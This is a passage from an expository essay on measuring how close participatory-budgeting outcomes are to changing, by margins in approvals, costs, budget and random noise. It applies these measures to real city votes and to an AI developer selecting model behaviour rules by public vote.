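An item can also gain support from people who did not vote. Boehmer and colleagues count how many new voters, each approving only that item, would be needed to get it chosen. They recommend this measure to organisers who want to publish only one, because it is easy to explain and anyone can calculate it by adding voters and rerunning the method. Under GreedyAV it equals the number of added approvals, and under Phragmén it is never larger than the optimist measure.

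Equal Shares behaves less predictably, because every new voter shrinks everyone else's part of the budget. If one new voter approves only item e, each of the eleven voters starts with 10/11 of a unit instead of 1. The supporters of b, c and d previously had exactly enough money for their items, so now they can't afford them. The two supporters of e have 20/11 units between them, which is also too little. Equal Shares therefore buys nothing, and the completion step determines the whole list.

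If Phragmén completes the selection, the supporters of b, c, d and e can all pay at the same moment. The alphabetical tie-break selects the first three, which gives the original list. Raising allowances instead would take the method straight from an empty list to one with all four items, which cost 11 in total. That is over the budget, so the list stays empty. If GreedyAV then spends the money, it selects a and c, and the new voter would have removed b and d without helping e. With a second new voter, Equal Shares chooses e. An item can also win with a certain number of new voters and lose with one more. When Boehmer and colleagues added voters, they found two Warsaw projects that moved in and out of the list several times.

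The last approval-based measure looks at an item's existing supporters. Under a proportional method, an item can lose because its supporters spend their money on other items they approve. Boehmer and colleagues pick some of these supporters at random, delete all their other approvals, and find the smallest number of supporters that gives the item at least a 50% chance of winning. Suppose z1 and z2 also approved item e. Item e would still lose, because they would spend all their money on b. If they dropped b, they and x1 would together have 3 units to spend on e, which costs 2, so e would win.

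Supporters can't always make an item win by dropping their other approvals. Under Equal Shares, item a's supporters start 1 unit short of its cost, so they couldn't afford it even if they dropped every other item. Yet one extra approval from any of the z voters would get item a chosen first.

Publishing a measure that rewards people for hiding part of what they support raises an obvious worry. Boehmer and colleagues reply that organisers can calculate it only after the vote, and that the next vote will probably be very different because the city will have built some of the popular projects. The second point is weaker for behaviour rules. A developer that repeats a vote could put much the same sentences on the ballot each time, so supporters of a losing sentence could use what they learned from one vote in the next.

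### Results from 551 elections

Boehmer and colleagues used only elections in which both Phragmén and Equal Shares finished within a second, so their 551 elections probably exclude some of the largest. When Phragmén completed the Equal Shares selection, 3,639 projects lost.

To compare projects of different sizes, they divided the approvals a project had by the total it would have needed. A project with 20 approvals that needs 80 more scores 0.2, and a score near 1 means a near miss. For the measure based on rivals, the score is the share of supporters who could keep approving other projects. The table gives the correlations between the scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

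| | Optimist | 50% | Pessimist | New voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.98 | | | |
| Pessimist | 0.87 | 0.94 | | |
| New voters | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 | |
| Dropping rivals | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The measures that add support mostly agree about which projects came close to winning. Some agreement is inevitable because they all start from the same number of approvals. But about 10% of projects would have needed almost twice as many approvals in the worst case as in the best, so giving their supporters a single number could mislead them considerably.

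The worst case may matter less in practice. When Boehmer and colleagues added approvals at random, almost every project went quickly from nearly no chance of winning to near certainty, even when its optimist and pessimist measures were far apart. A project needed about as many added approvals for a 2% chance of winning as for a 98% chance. The 50% measure is therefore a good estimate of how many approvals a project fell short by, if the extra support would have come from a broad mix of voters. The optimist measure is the right one for an organised campaign, which can choose whom to persuade.

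Dropping rivals would have been enough for 1,605 of the 3,639 losing projects (44%) to win. The correlations in the last row of the table cover only these 1,605. Dropping rivals almost never helped a project that needed to at least double its approvals. The other 2,034 projects varied widely, and some, like item a, were only a few approvals short. With Phragmén alone, the figure was 1,484 of 3,513 projects (42%). Even under GreedyAV, where voters have no money to save, dropping rivals could have made 862 of 3,581 projects (24%) win by lowering the rivals' totals.

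A project did not always do better when more of its supporters dropped their other approvals. In one GreedyAV election, a project was almost certain to win if a few of its supporters did this, but certain to lose if many did. Removing approvals from several rivals at once can let another project win and use the money.

### Chosen items and whole lists

Boehmer and colleagues designed these measures for losing projects, whose supporters want to know what went wrong. A developer about to train a model also needs to know how secure the chosen behaviour rules are. For that, we can count the approvals a chosen item would have to lose to drop out. The table gives both margins for the ten-voter example, with a plus sign for approvals a losing item would have to gain to get in and a minus sign for approvals a chosen item would have to lose to drop out.

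| Item | GreedyAV | Equal Shares alone | Equal Shares completed by Phragmén |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| b | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| c | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| d | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| e | +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |

Under GreedyAV, item a has six approvals and b has four. If a lost two approvals, it would tie with b and win the alphabetical tie-break. If it lost three, it would come second, and the 6 units left would not cover its cost of 7.

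Under Equal Shares alone, each chosen item needs all of its supporters. If z4 withdrew support from b, the other three z voters would have 3 units and could not buy it. The method would choose only c and d, at a cost of 5, and leave 5 units unspent. If Phragmén is then used to spend them, the three remaining supporters of b need to earn only one more unit between them and can soon buy it. With two supporters, b would become affordable at the same moment as e and win the tie. It would come too late only if it had a single supporter, because e would already have used 2 of the 5 units.

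The margin also depends on the completion step. Suppose z4 withdraws and the organiser instead raises allowances in small increments. When each allowance reaches 7/6 of a unit, the supporters of item a can just afford it, and they spend everything they have. Item b becomes affordable at 4/3 of a unit, but a and b together cost 11, so the procedure stops with only a on the list. With the same ballots and main selection method, item b's margin is therefore 3 under one completion step and 1 under the other. A developer cannot publish a meaningful margin for Equal Shares without saying how it would spend the remainder.

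Counting only the approvals an item loses also misses changes to other items' approvals that could remove it. With Phragmén completing the selection, b would have to lose three approvals to drop off the list, but a single added approval for a would also remove it, if it came from z1, who would still approve b. The seven supporters of a would then buy it first, for 1 unit each, and the other z voters could no longer afford b. The final list would be a and c.

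The outcome margin accounts for this by counting the fewest changes, to any items on any ballots, that would alter the list at all. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* calls a single change to an approval a flip. In the ten-voter example, the outcome margin under GreedyAV is two flips. For instance, two more approvals for d would make it replace c. Under Equal Shares the margin is one flip, whether or not Phragmén is used to complete the list.

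The literature calls the outcome margin the robustness radius. The name comes from *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017), which applied it to committees elected by voters who rank the candidates. In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) studied it for approval ballots with a fixed number of winners and equal candidate costs. If the candidates with the most approvals win, the radius depends only on the gap in approvals between the last winner and the first loser, apart from ties. For Phragmén, finding the radius is NP-hard.

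A developer could therefore publish an exact outcome margin without special software if it counted every behaviour rule as one place on the list and filled the places with the most-approved rules first. It could not do this if it measured length in ideas or words, even under GreedyAV.

### Why the fewest flips are hard to find

When items have unequal costs, there can be a way to help an item that takes far fewer changes than giving it approvals. Suppose a list can hold ten ideas and three behaviour rules compete for it. The longest has eight ideas and 60 approvals, the shortest has three ideas and 59 approvals, and the third has four ideas and only 20 approvals. Ties go to the longest. GreedyAV accepts the longest rule, which leaves too little room for either of the others.

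The four-idea rule would need 41 more approvals to overtake the longest one. But if the three-idea rule gained two approvals, GreedyAV would accept it first and have seven places left. The longest rule would no longer fit, so the four-idea rule would get in without gaining any approvals. An organised group could therefore get its preferred rule accepted by promoting a different one, without drawing attention to the rule it cares about.

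Finding the fewest flips therefore requires considering changes to every item, in every combination. Boehmer and colleagues prove in *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* that this is NP-hard for GreedyAV, even with one voter. A small version of their construction shows why. The budget is 207, and ties go to the item higher in the table.

| Number of items | Cost of each | Does the voter approve them? |
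|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72, 74, 75 and 78 | No |
| 5 | 69 | Yes |
| 3 | 56 | Yes |
| 1 (the target) | 55 | Yes |

GreedyAV accepts three items that cost 69 each, which uses the whole budget. To get the target chosen with two flips, the voter has to approve two of the first four items, so that GreedyAV considers them first, and these two must leave exactly 55 of the budget. The items that cost 74 and 78 leave that amount. The items that cost 72 and 78 leave 57, so GreedyAV accepts an item that costs 56 instead of the target. The items that cost 75 and 78 leave 54, which is too little for the target.

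The costs of the first four items exceed 69 by 3, 5, 6 and 9, and the voter needs two of these numbers that add up to exactly 14. This is easy with four numbers, but nobody knows a fast method that always works with hundreds of large ones. A fast method for finding the fewest flips would also solve this problem quickly. The difficulty comes from combining unequal costs, not from the number of ballots.

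Boehmer and colleagues show that finding the fewest flips is easy for both greedy methods when all items cost the same. Behaviour rules measured in ideas have costs that differ but are small whole numbers. For GreedyAV with costs like these, they found neither a fast algorithm nor a proof that none is likely to exist. Their exact algorithm is practical for short ballots. The main factor in its running time grows as 3 to the power of the number of items, which is about 59,000 for 10 items but a 132-digit number for the 275 statements of 2023. For Phragmén and both versions of Equal Shares, the problem remains NP-hard even when all items cost the same.

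When an exact search is impossible, a program can still look for small changes that flip the result. *Assessing the accuracy of the Australian Senate count* (2022) calls the smallest change found this way the apparent margin. The true margin may be lower, because the program may have missed a smaller change. If a developer finds a two-approval change, it has proved that its list is fragile, and anyone can confirm this by rerunning the selection method. But if the search finds nothing below 40, an organised group might still have needed fewer than 40. To rule that out, the developer needs an exact method, or a selection method and costs simple enough to have one.

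## How far a cost must change to flip the result

A losing item can also win without any new approvals if its cost falls. In the ten-voter example, GreedyAV skips item b because b costs 4 and only 3 units remain in the budget. If b had listed three kinds of danger instead of four, it would have cost 3, fitted the budget and replaced c.

Boehmer and colleagues define the cost-reduction measure of a losing item as the highest cost at which the item would win if nothing else changed. For item b under GreedyAV this is 3, so b would win if it cost 1 unit less. The same definition works for every selection method, whereas measuring changes in approvals required several definitions.

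### Finding the highest winning cost

Boehmer and colleagues show that a single run of the selection method is enough to find the highest cost at which an item would be selected, so there is no need to test costs one by one. They run the method without the item, because an item doesn't affect the others until it is selected. Before each selection, they calculate the highest cost at which the item would have been selected next. The largest of these is the item's highest winning cost.

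Under GreedyAV, cost doesn't affect the order in which items are considered, so the most an item can cost and still be funded is the money left when its turn comes. Under Phragmén, an item's cost can't exceed either the money its supporters hold or the remaining budget, so the limit at each purchase is the smaller of the two.

Equal Shares takes slightly more work. Suppose the method is about to buy another item whose supporters each pay at most a fraction q of its cost. The item under study could come first at any cost x up to the largest that satisfies

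Σ min(bᵢ, q × x) = x,

where bᵢ is again the money that supporter i has left. The supporters must be able to pay x in full without anyone paying more than the fraction q of it. Before the first purchase in the example, q is 1/4, for item b. The six supporters of item a hold 1 unit each, so they can pay 6 in total, and each would pay only a sixth of that. Item a therefore wins at a cost of 6, one less than its actual cost.

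### How far a chosen item's cost can rise

For a chosen item, the corresponding measure is how far its cost could rise before it dropped out. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2024) calls this the item's winning margin. The table gives the highest cost at which each item in the example wins.

| Item | Actual cost | GreedyAV | Equal Shares alone | Equal Shares completed by Phragmén |
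|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| d | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| e | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

GreedyCost and Phragmén give the same figures as the last column.

Under GreedyAV, item a could cost the entire budget and still win, because it comes first regardless of cost. Items d and e would have to be free to win. Judged by cost alone, d seems to have no chance, although it needs only two more approvals.

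Under Equal Shares alone, any rise in the cost of b, c or d makes that item unaffordable. The list leaves 1 unit of the budget unspent, but that unit belongs to voter x1, who supports none of the three. A cost increase can therefore make a chosen item unaffordable even when the unspent budget would cover the increase.

If Phragmén is used to complete the list, any one of the three items can cost 1 more and still be selected, because its supporters can keep earning until the spare unit is used up. The result is different if the list is completed by raising everyone's allowance in small steps. If b cost 5, the supporters of a could afford a before the z voters could afford b. Adding b would then bring the total to 12, which is over budget, so the procedure would stop with only a on the list.

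A change in one item's cost can also determine whether another is selected. If a's cost rises from 7 to 8 under GreedyAV, a stays on the list, but only 2 units are left and d replaces c. If a's cost falls to 6, there is room for b, and c is again left out. A developer would therefore also want to know the smallest change to any item's cost that alters the list, which is one unit in this example. This measure would extend the published ones and be modelled on the outcome margin.

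### Changing the total budget

Boehmer and colleagues suggest another measure for future work, the minimum budget at which a losing item would win. This needs a more careful definition under GreedyAV. With a budget of only 2, item d would be the sole winner, because everything more popular would be too expensive. The smallest rise or fall from the actual budget that would make the item win is more informative, but for GreedyAV it extends their proposal.

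In the example, a budget of 9 selects a and d, a budget of 10 selects a and c, and a budget of 11 selects a and b. Item c loses its place when the budget rises from 10 to 11 and regains it only at 14. *A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (Faliszewski and Talmon, 2018) shows that both greedy methods can drop a chosen item when the budget increases. For behaviour rules, this means someone who wants a sentence on the list cannot assume that a longer list would help.

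Equal Shares is even more sensitive to a budget cut. With a budget of 9, each voter has 0.9 units and no item is affordable, so the list is empty before completion, although b, c and d together cost exactly 9. Raising the budget changes nothing until it reaches 11⅔, when the supporters of a can pay for it and the list becomes a and b.

Kraiczy and colleagues have published a margin of this type for a simplified version of Equal Shares, in which everyone who helps to pay for an item pays the same amount. They calculate the smallest increase in each voter's allowance that changes either the list or the set of voters paying for an item. For the ten voters, it is 1/6 of a unit. They designed the calculation as a faster completion step, but the figure also shows how close the list is to changing. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of voters, so a large vote would not be an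 obstacle.

### Cost margins and approval margins in real votes

To compare projects across their 551 elections, Boehmer and colleagues took the highest cost at which each losing project would have won and divided it by the project's actual cost. A score near 1 again means the project nearly won. With Equal Shares completed by Phragmén, these scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.79 with the four measures that add support, and at 0.63 with the measure based on dropping rivals. The four measures that add support correlate more strongly with one another than with the cost scores, so cost margins add some information beyond them.

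Extra approvals were more effective than a lower cost for most projects, but for many a lower cost was more effective. The connection was much weaker under GreedyAV, where many projects, like item d, came up for selection when the money had nearly run out, so no realistic saving could help them.

The clearest example comes from Wieliczka, Poland, which in April 2023 held the first budget vote to use Equal Shares. According to the organisers' results page, *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023), 6,586 residents voted on 64 environmental projects with a budget of 1 million złoty. The method chose 30 projects costing 995,079 złoty in total. Boehmer and colleagues examined three of the losing projects in detail. In the table, the extra approvals come from new voters who approve nothing else.

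| Project | Cost in złoty | Approvals | Extra approvals needed | Cost cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, a nature trail | 100,000 | 496 | about 3% | 20% |
| 18, a mural at a school | 51,600 | 163 | about 25% | about 20% |
| 67, a flower meadow | 16,500 | 140 | about 15% | 70% |

Project 21 lost mainly to project 6, a plan to improve green areas that many of the same people supported. In the round-by-round count in *Wieliczka Zielony Milion 2023* (2023), project 6 had 463 effective votes and project 21 had 447 shortly before the method funded project 6. About 16 more supporters, or 3% of 496, would have closed the gap. The method could then have funded project 21 first, before its supporters spent 40,000 złoty on project 6.

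Lowering a project's cost does not add supporters. When project 21's turn came, its supporters had 93,900 złoty left, which suggests a cut of about 6% would have been enough. The measured figure was 20%, probably because of the completion step. The winning list left less than 5,000 złoty unspent, so adding project 21 would have pushed the total over the budget unless other projects dropped out. In that case, the procedure would have stopped at a smaller allowance, when the same supporters had less money.

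Project 16, which also lost, cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998. Cutting its cost by 2 złoty might still not have changed the result, for the same reason. An organiser who publishes a cost margin should therefore rerun the whole procedure, including completion, instead of reporting how much money an item's supporters lacked in the final round.

Project 18, the mural, had too few supporters. They started with 50,992 złoty between them, less than the mural cost, so they could not have paid for it even if they had approved nothing else. Approvals from new voters, who would have brought their full allowances, would have helped more than extra approvals from existing voters.

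Project 67, a meadow, had the opposite problem. Its supporters began with 43,797 złoty, more than two and a half times its cost, but spent almost all of it on other projects first. The cost would have had to fall to about 5,000 złoty to match what they had left. Yet about 21 new supporters would have been enough for the meadow to win, so the cost margin alone makes it look much further from winning than it was.

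### Authors who choose their own costs

These margins treat costs as given, but the people who propose items can often choose them. *Strategic Cost Selection in Participatory Budgeting* models this choice as a game in which all proposers know the votes in advance. Each asks for as much money as possible while still winning, but never less than the project needs. The paper studies Nash equilibria, which are sets of costs from which no proposer could gain by changing only their own cost. A later version appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

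Under GreedyAV, the most popular project costs the entire budget in every equilibrium. Under GreedyCost, if the minimum costs are low enough, there is only one equilibrium, in which every project wins at a cost proportional to its approvals. With the ten voters' ballots, item a would cost 3.75 units, b 2.5, c 1.875, d 1.25 and e 0.625, for a total of 10.

Equal Shares, in the version that compares fractions of cost, always has an equilibrium too. The proposer of the most popular item sets its cost to the whole budget its supporters hold, and the process repeats among the remaining voters. Item a would cost 6 and b would cost 4, leaving no budget for the other items. Phragmén does not always have an equilibrium. Faliszewski and colleagues construct a vote with six items and six voters in which, whatever the costs, some proposer has a reason to change theirs.

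They also calculated margins for real votes, including one in the Wesoła district of Warsaw and one in Amsterdam. Unless a project had relatively few approvals, its proposers could usually have asked for much more money and still won. They therefore advise proposers to ask for enough to do the project properly, rather than cut the cost as far as possible in the hope of winning.

Someone writing a behaviour rule could respond to the same incentive by putting more ideas into a sentence. Under GreedyAV, item a could include three more virtues and still win. However, the game assumes that cost does not affect approvals, which the paper describes as a simplification. A larger park probably appeals to most people who wanted a small one, but each idea added to a sentence gives readers another reason not to approve it. Voters may therefore keep behaviour rules short even when the selection method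 would let longer ones win.

### What a behaviour rule could cost

A cost margin for behaviour rules is useful only to the extent that their costs resemble those of a city's projects. Project costs are amounts of money that add up, and the city cannot spend more than it has. The city can sometimes lower a project's cost without changing the project, for instance by finding a less expensive contractor.

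There is precedent for measuring cost by the number of distinct ideas, which Anthropic limited to 95 in 2023. But people's counts can differ by more than the margin. Item b, which requires warnings about medical, legal, financial and physical dangers, counts as four ideas here. Someone else could reasonably count it as one, a duty to warn of danger, and at a cost of 1 it would win easily under GreedyAV. Also, when two rules share an idea, their combined cost is less than the sum of their separate costs. Finally, removing an idea to lower a rule's cost produces a different rule, and the z voters might not all approve a version of item b without financial dangers.

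Length in words is easier to count, and the lengths of separate statements can be summed. But an editor can shorten a statement without changing its meaning. Item b has 12 words, and "Warn of medical, legal, financial and physical dangers" has only 8. A cost margin in words is therefore easy to act on but not very meaningful, since an editor could erase it without consulting anyone. Editing can also add words. For clarity, the 2023 moderators expanded "Never sexually harass" from three words to a full sentence of seven, which would have more than doubled the statement's cost if the budget had been in words.

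Lost helpfulness is closer to what people usually mean by a cost. A rule that makes a model refuse more requests makes it less helpful to its users, and a developer could set a limit on the total loss. But the losses depend on the combination of rules. Two rules that make a model refuse the same requests cost less together than the sum of their separate costs. Some rules, such as one asking for clear answers, might make the model more helpful and so have a negative cost, which none of the four selection methods allows for. To show participants each rule's cost, the developer would also have to test every rule on a model before the vote.

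Training effort varies little between rules if the developer uses the 2023 method, in which a model compares responses against one principle at a time. The effort of checking compliance could vary a great deal, since testing whether a model gives sources is simpler than testing whether it is fair. Staff hours spent on checking add up reasonably well, are limited, and could fall with better testing tools without any change to the rule. Checking effort is therefore the closest match to the cost of a city project, and the strongest case for cost margins. One drawback is that a vague rule would take more hours to check than a precise one, so GreedyCost would favour rules that are easy to test over equally popular rules that are hard to test.

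### Equal costs and the developer's influence

A developer could avoid these problems by giving every behaviour rule the same cost. The budget then becomes a limit on the number of rules, and cost margins for individual rules are no longer useful, because each rule always takes up one whole place.

The total budget still matters, because we can measure how many places must be added to the list before a losing rule gets in. With three places, GreedyAV would choose a, b and c, so d would need one more place and e two more. When costs are equal, adding places never removes a chosen rule under GreedyAV. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) notes that it still can under Equal Shares.

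If costs differ, whoever sets them has power over the result. The same survey describes work by Baumeister, Boes and Hillebrand on organisers who set an item's cost or the budget limit to force an item onto the list or keep it off. In the ten-voter example, small changes can be enough. A developer using GreedyAV could put b, c or d beside a on the list by setting the budget at 11, 10 or 9, without changing any ballot. It could do the same by counting item a as six, seven or eight ideas.

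In a city's participatory budget, residents usually propose the costs and officials check them. An AI developer might write the instructions for counting costs, apply them, set the budget and then train its own model on the selected list. It could also make a narrow result look secure, or a secure one look narrow, by changing how it counts. Fixing the budget and publishing every item's cost before voting starts would remove most of this freedom. If independent counters disagree about a cost, the developer could run the selection method with each figure and publish any change in the list.

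## Second view: how likely random error is to change the result

The smallest set of changes that would flip a result may be unlikely to happen by chance. In the ten-voter example, Equal Shares has an outcome margin of one flip, whether or not Phragmén completes the list. With ten voters and five items, there are 50 possible single flips. Of these, 20 change the list under Equal Shares alone, but only 4 do when Phragmén completes it, and all 4 are added approvals for item a from z voters. A random flip is therefore five times as likely to change the list without the completion step.

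Under GreedyAV the outcome margin is two flips, and 55 of the 1,225 possible pairs of flips change the list. Two random errors would therefore leave the list unchanged more than 95% of the time. The margin is the fewest flips a well-informed opponent would need to change the list, and most ballot mistakes are not made by such an opponent.

Careless or arbitrary votes are probably common. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer and colleagues note that over 30% of the elections in Pabulib, a public library of real budget votes, have at least 25 projects, so some voters may not have read about them all. Typically only 4% to 10% of a city's residents vote, and some vote only because they saw an advertisement at a convenient moment. Votes on short statements can be hasty too. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed 119 consultations on Polis, the platform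 Anthropic used in 2023. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes, roughly one every nine seconds, and fewer than one in ten are known to have come back for a second session.

The alternative to counting flips is to add a known amount of random error to the ballots and see how often the list changes.

### How the noise model works

Flipping every mark with the same small probability is the most obvious way to add error, but it makes ballots unrealistically long because most voters approve only a few items. At a flip probability of 10%, a voter who approves 2 items out of 50 would on average lose 0.2 approvals and gain 4.8, more than tripling the number of items approved.

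Boehmer and colleagues use a resampling model instead, which works as follows:

1. Choose a noise level φ between 0 and 1.
2. For each voter, calculate p, the share of all items that the voter approves.
3. Go through the voter's ballot item by item. With probability 1 − φ, leave the mark as it is. With probability φ, discard it and draw a new one, which is an approval with probability p and a blank with probability 1 − p.
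4. Run the selection method on the altered ballots and compare the list with the original.

Voter y1 in the example approves two of the five items, so p is 0.4. At a noise level of 10%, each of the two approvals disappears with probability 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and each of the three blanks becomes an approval with probability 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The expected loss is 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 approvals and the expected gain is 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the ballot keeps its length on average. (The paper says the model keeps the length stable. That is true if p is the share of items approved, but not if p is 1 divided by the number of approved items, as the paper prints it.) The share of y1's marks that change is lower than the noise level, under 5% on average, because many redrawn marks come out the same as before.

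The model does not favour any item. If an item has A approvals and the average item has M, its expected total after the noise is

(1 − φ) × A + φ × M.

Each item's expected total moves the same fraction of the way towards the average, so the expected order stays the same. Only random scatter around those expected totals can change the order.

Suppose 1,000 voters each approve half the items on a ballot, and one behaviour rule leads another by 500 approvals to 480. Someone who wanted to reverse their order would need to flip about 20 marks. At a noise level of 10%, about 100 of the marks for these two rules change, but most of the changes cancel out, so the order reverses only about 3% of the time.

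Calculating these probabilities exactly is usually intractable, as is finding the fewest flips, so Boehmer and colleagues estimate them with repeated trials. They raise the noise level from 0 to 25% in one-percentage-point steps and run 100 trials at each step. The 50%-winner threshold is the lowest noise level at which the list changes in at least half of the trials, so a low threshold means a fragile list. Researchers first developed this measure for single-winner elections.

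The paper acknowledges that the 25% ceiling is arbitrary, but a result that survives this much noise is stable by any ordinary standard. The thresholds are also estimates. With 100 trials, a true probability of 50% will often appear as 45% or 55%, so a threshold could easily be off by a step or two.

### Results from 460 elections

Boehmer and colleagues applied the model to the 460 approval-based votes in Pabulib on which Equal Shares ran in two minutes or less. They used the version of Equal Shares that compares fractions of cost, completed by raising voters' allowances and then spending any remainder with GreedyAV. The table shows how many votes had a threshold at or below each of three noise levels.

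| Selection method | 25% or lower | 10% or lower | 5% or lower | Median threshold, where 25% or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyAV | 77 | 34 | 17 | 12% |
| GreedyCost | 128 | 67 | 41 | 10% |
| Phragmén | 151 | 86 | 47 | 9% |
| Equal Shares | 187 | 121 | 75 | 7% |

Most results were stable under every method. Even with Equal Shares, 273 of the 460 lists (59%) had a threshold above 25%. But 75 (16%) had a threshold of 5% or lower, including 24 with a threshold of 1% or lower. Under GreedyAV, 17 lists (4%) had a threshold of 5% or lower.

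The greedy methods are more stable because noise can change their lists only by changing the order of the items. Under the proportional methods, an extra approval can also change who pays for an item, which affects what those voters can afford later. This may not be a reason to avoid proportional methods, since a stable list can still leave a large group with nothing.

The threshold counts any change to the list of funded projects, however small, but for every method and noise level tested, more than 95% of the funded projects stayed funded on average. In the 257 elections where at least one method had a threshold of 25% or lower, the average was still above 90%. Usually one funded project was much closer to losing its place than the rest. That project tended to be expensive, except under GreedyAV.

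The completion step made almost as much difference as the choice of method. When Equal Shares only raised allowances, without GreedyAV at the end, the number of lists with a threshold of 25% or lower rose from 187 to 223. With no completion at all, it was 216. Another procedure assumes that voters benefit very slightly from projects they didn't approve, just enough for the method to keep buying until nothing more fits. This reduced the number to 114, lower than for Phragmén or GreedyCost. A developer worried about the stability of Equal Shares could therefore change the completion step before giving up the method.

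A developer cannot use these figures to predict how stable its own list will be. Among the fragile results under Equal Shares, Boehmer and colleagues found almost no relationship between the threshold and the number of voters, the number of projects, the budget or the length of ballots. They left out the stable results, so a large turnout may still make a fragile result less likely, but it does not guarantee a stable one. A vote can also be stable under one method and fragile under another. In the Warsaw neighbourhood of Sielce in 2019, nine projects had between 290 and 303 approvals, so GreedyAV's list was fragile. The other three methods also took the projects' very different costs into account, and their lists hardly changed at any noise level tested.

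### A Warsaw project that depended on two others

The most fragile GreedyAV result came from the 2019 vote in Wrzeciono Młociny, another part of Warsaw. Three of its projects, labelled K, L and M here, show how noise can reveal a weakness that is hard to see in the totals.

| Project | Approvals | Cost in złoty | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 269 | 30,000 | Yes |
| L | 268 | 185,472 | No |
| M | 209 | 80,700 | Yes |

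When GreedyAV reached project L, too little money remained to fund it. The method skipped L and later funded M, which had 59 fewer approvals but cost less than half as much. K was only one approval ahead of L but also won ties, so L needed two changes to overtake it, such as two more approvals for L, or one more for L and one fewer for K.

If L had overtaken K, GreedyAV would have had enough money left to fund L. The costs imply that less than 30,000 złoty would then have remained, too little for K or M. M's place therefore depended on a gap of two flips between K and L, which anyone looking only at M's approvals would have missed. Unequal costs made this dependence possible, as in the earlier example with three behaviour rules.

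A small amount of random error makes M's funding uncertain. At a noise level of 0.1%, about 10 approvals change across the whole election, and M's chance of being funded falls to 77%. At 1%, about 102 approvals change, or 0.24% of the total by the paper's count, and M's chance is 47.5%, while L's rises to 52.5%. L has several ways to win because it could also overtake any of three other funded projects, which had between 270 and 274 approvals.

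Under the proportional methods, results changed at even lower noise levels. In one election, a project with 1,563 approvals won under Equal Shares without noise, but its chance of winning fell to 49% at a noise level of 0.1%, which changes about 55 approvals. Whenever it lost at low noise levels, the same four cheaper projects replaced it, so voters were in effect choosing between one large project and those four together, although the ballot didn't present the choice that way.

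### Three types of fragile project

Projects whose chance of funding falls to about 50% at a noise level of only 1% can differ in how that chance changes as the noise increases. Boehmer and colleagues found all three of the patterns they describe among such projects in a single GreedyAV election.

One winning project, with 268 approvals, became less and less likely to win as the noise increased. Such a project wins partly by luck, as project M in Warsaw did, and the paper suggests there may be good grounds to reverse the decision. A losing project whose chance of winning rises quickly was unlucky to be left out.

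Another project, with 1,102 approvals, stayed near a 50% chance of winning, which indicates that it was effectively tied. A clearer case comes from a different election, where projects with 458 and 555 approvals won and projects with 457 and 554 lost. All four soon reached about a 50% chance of winning and stayed there. The paper proposes that a city could fund all the tied projects, or choose between them on other grounds, such as how well they fit together.

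The last project, with 1,145 approvals, recovered as more noise was added. This pattern is harder to interpret. The original decision may have been sound even though a few changes could overturn it, and the paper recommends examining each such case individually.

Effective ties would be the easiest case for a developer to handle, because it could include both of the behaviour rules tied for the last place on the list. A city has to find the money for an extra project, but Anthropic chose its limit of 95 ideas for comparability, and a list of 96 or 97 would probably have worked as well. A rule that got in by luck is harder to handle, since removing it means overriding the published result. The developer would need to say before the vote what it will do in such cases.

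### Sampling error at the 2023 cut-off

The 2023 public constitution has no published 50%-winner threshold, although one could be calculated from the released votes. The figures below are only illustrative. Like the earlier estimate for a mid-ranked statement, they assume about 139 votes per statement, 90 from opinion group A and 49 from group B. They also treat the estimated agreement as simply the share of votes that were "Agree".

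Take a statement with 85% agreement in each group, which puts it almost exactly at the cut-off of 0.723. The standard error, which measures how far the score would typically vary from one random sample to another, is approximately

√(0.85² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 90 + 0.85² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 49) ≈ 0.054.

The median statement scored 0.70, which is 0.023 below the cut-off, or less than half the standard error. If a statement's true score in the population were 0.70, it would still pass in about one sample out of three. A statement would have needed a score of about 0.82 to be two standard errors above the cut-off. Switching one vote has a smaller effect, about 0.017 in group B and 0.009 in group A.

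Most of this error came from the small number of votes on each statement rather than the number of participants. If all 708 listed members of group A and all 386 of group B had voted on the same statement, the standard error would have been about 0.019. Recruiting more people would have reduced the error, but so would asking the same people about fewer statements.

A short second round could do this for the statements near the cut-off. Gelauff distinguishes Polis consultations in which participants could get through most of the available statements from ones in which new statements kept arriving. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements in the first group and 15% in the second. The comparison does not prove that people finish a list because it is short, but a vote on 40 borderline statements would probably produce much fuller ballots than one on 275.

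The real error varied from statement to statement because Polis did not distribute votes evenly. From 2018 to early 2025, it was designed to favour statements that were new, drew agreement, or separated the opinion groups. Gelauff calculates that after ten votes, a statement everyone agreed with had 121 times the priority of one everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. Statements near the 2023 cut-off may therefore have had more than 139 votes, unless they arrived late. The standard error at the cut-off would be about 0.04 with 300 votes and about 0.08 with 60.

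The opinion groups are a further source of uncertainty. In their announcement of the results, Huang and colleagues say that their picture of the two groups used raw data from before they removed invalid participants. This probably explains why the groups add up to 1,094 people when the sample had 1,002. The groups might also have come out differently, because Polis updates them continually during a vote, starting each time from the previous result, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got a different number from the one reported in 42 of 112 consultations, usually a higher one. With three groups instead of two, every score would be a product of three rates, and the statements could rank differently. A full test would recalculate the groups in every trial.

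### Careless votes, different voters and changing opinions

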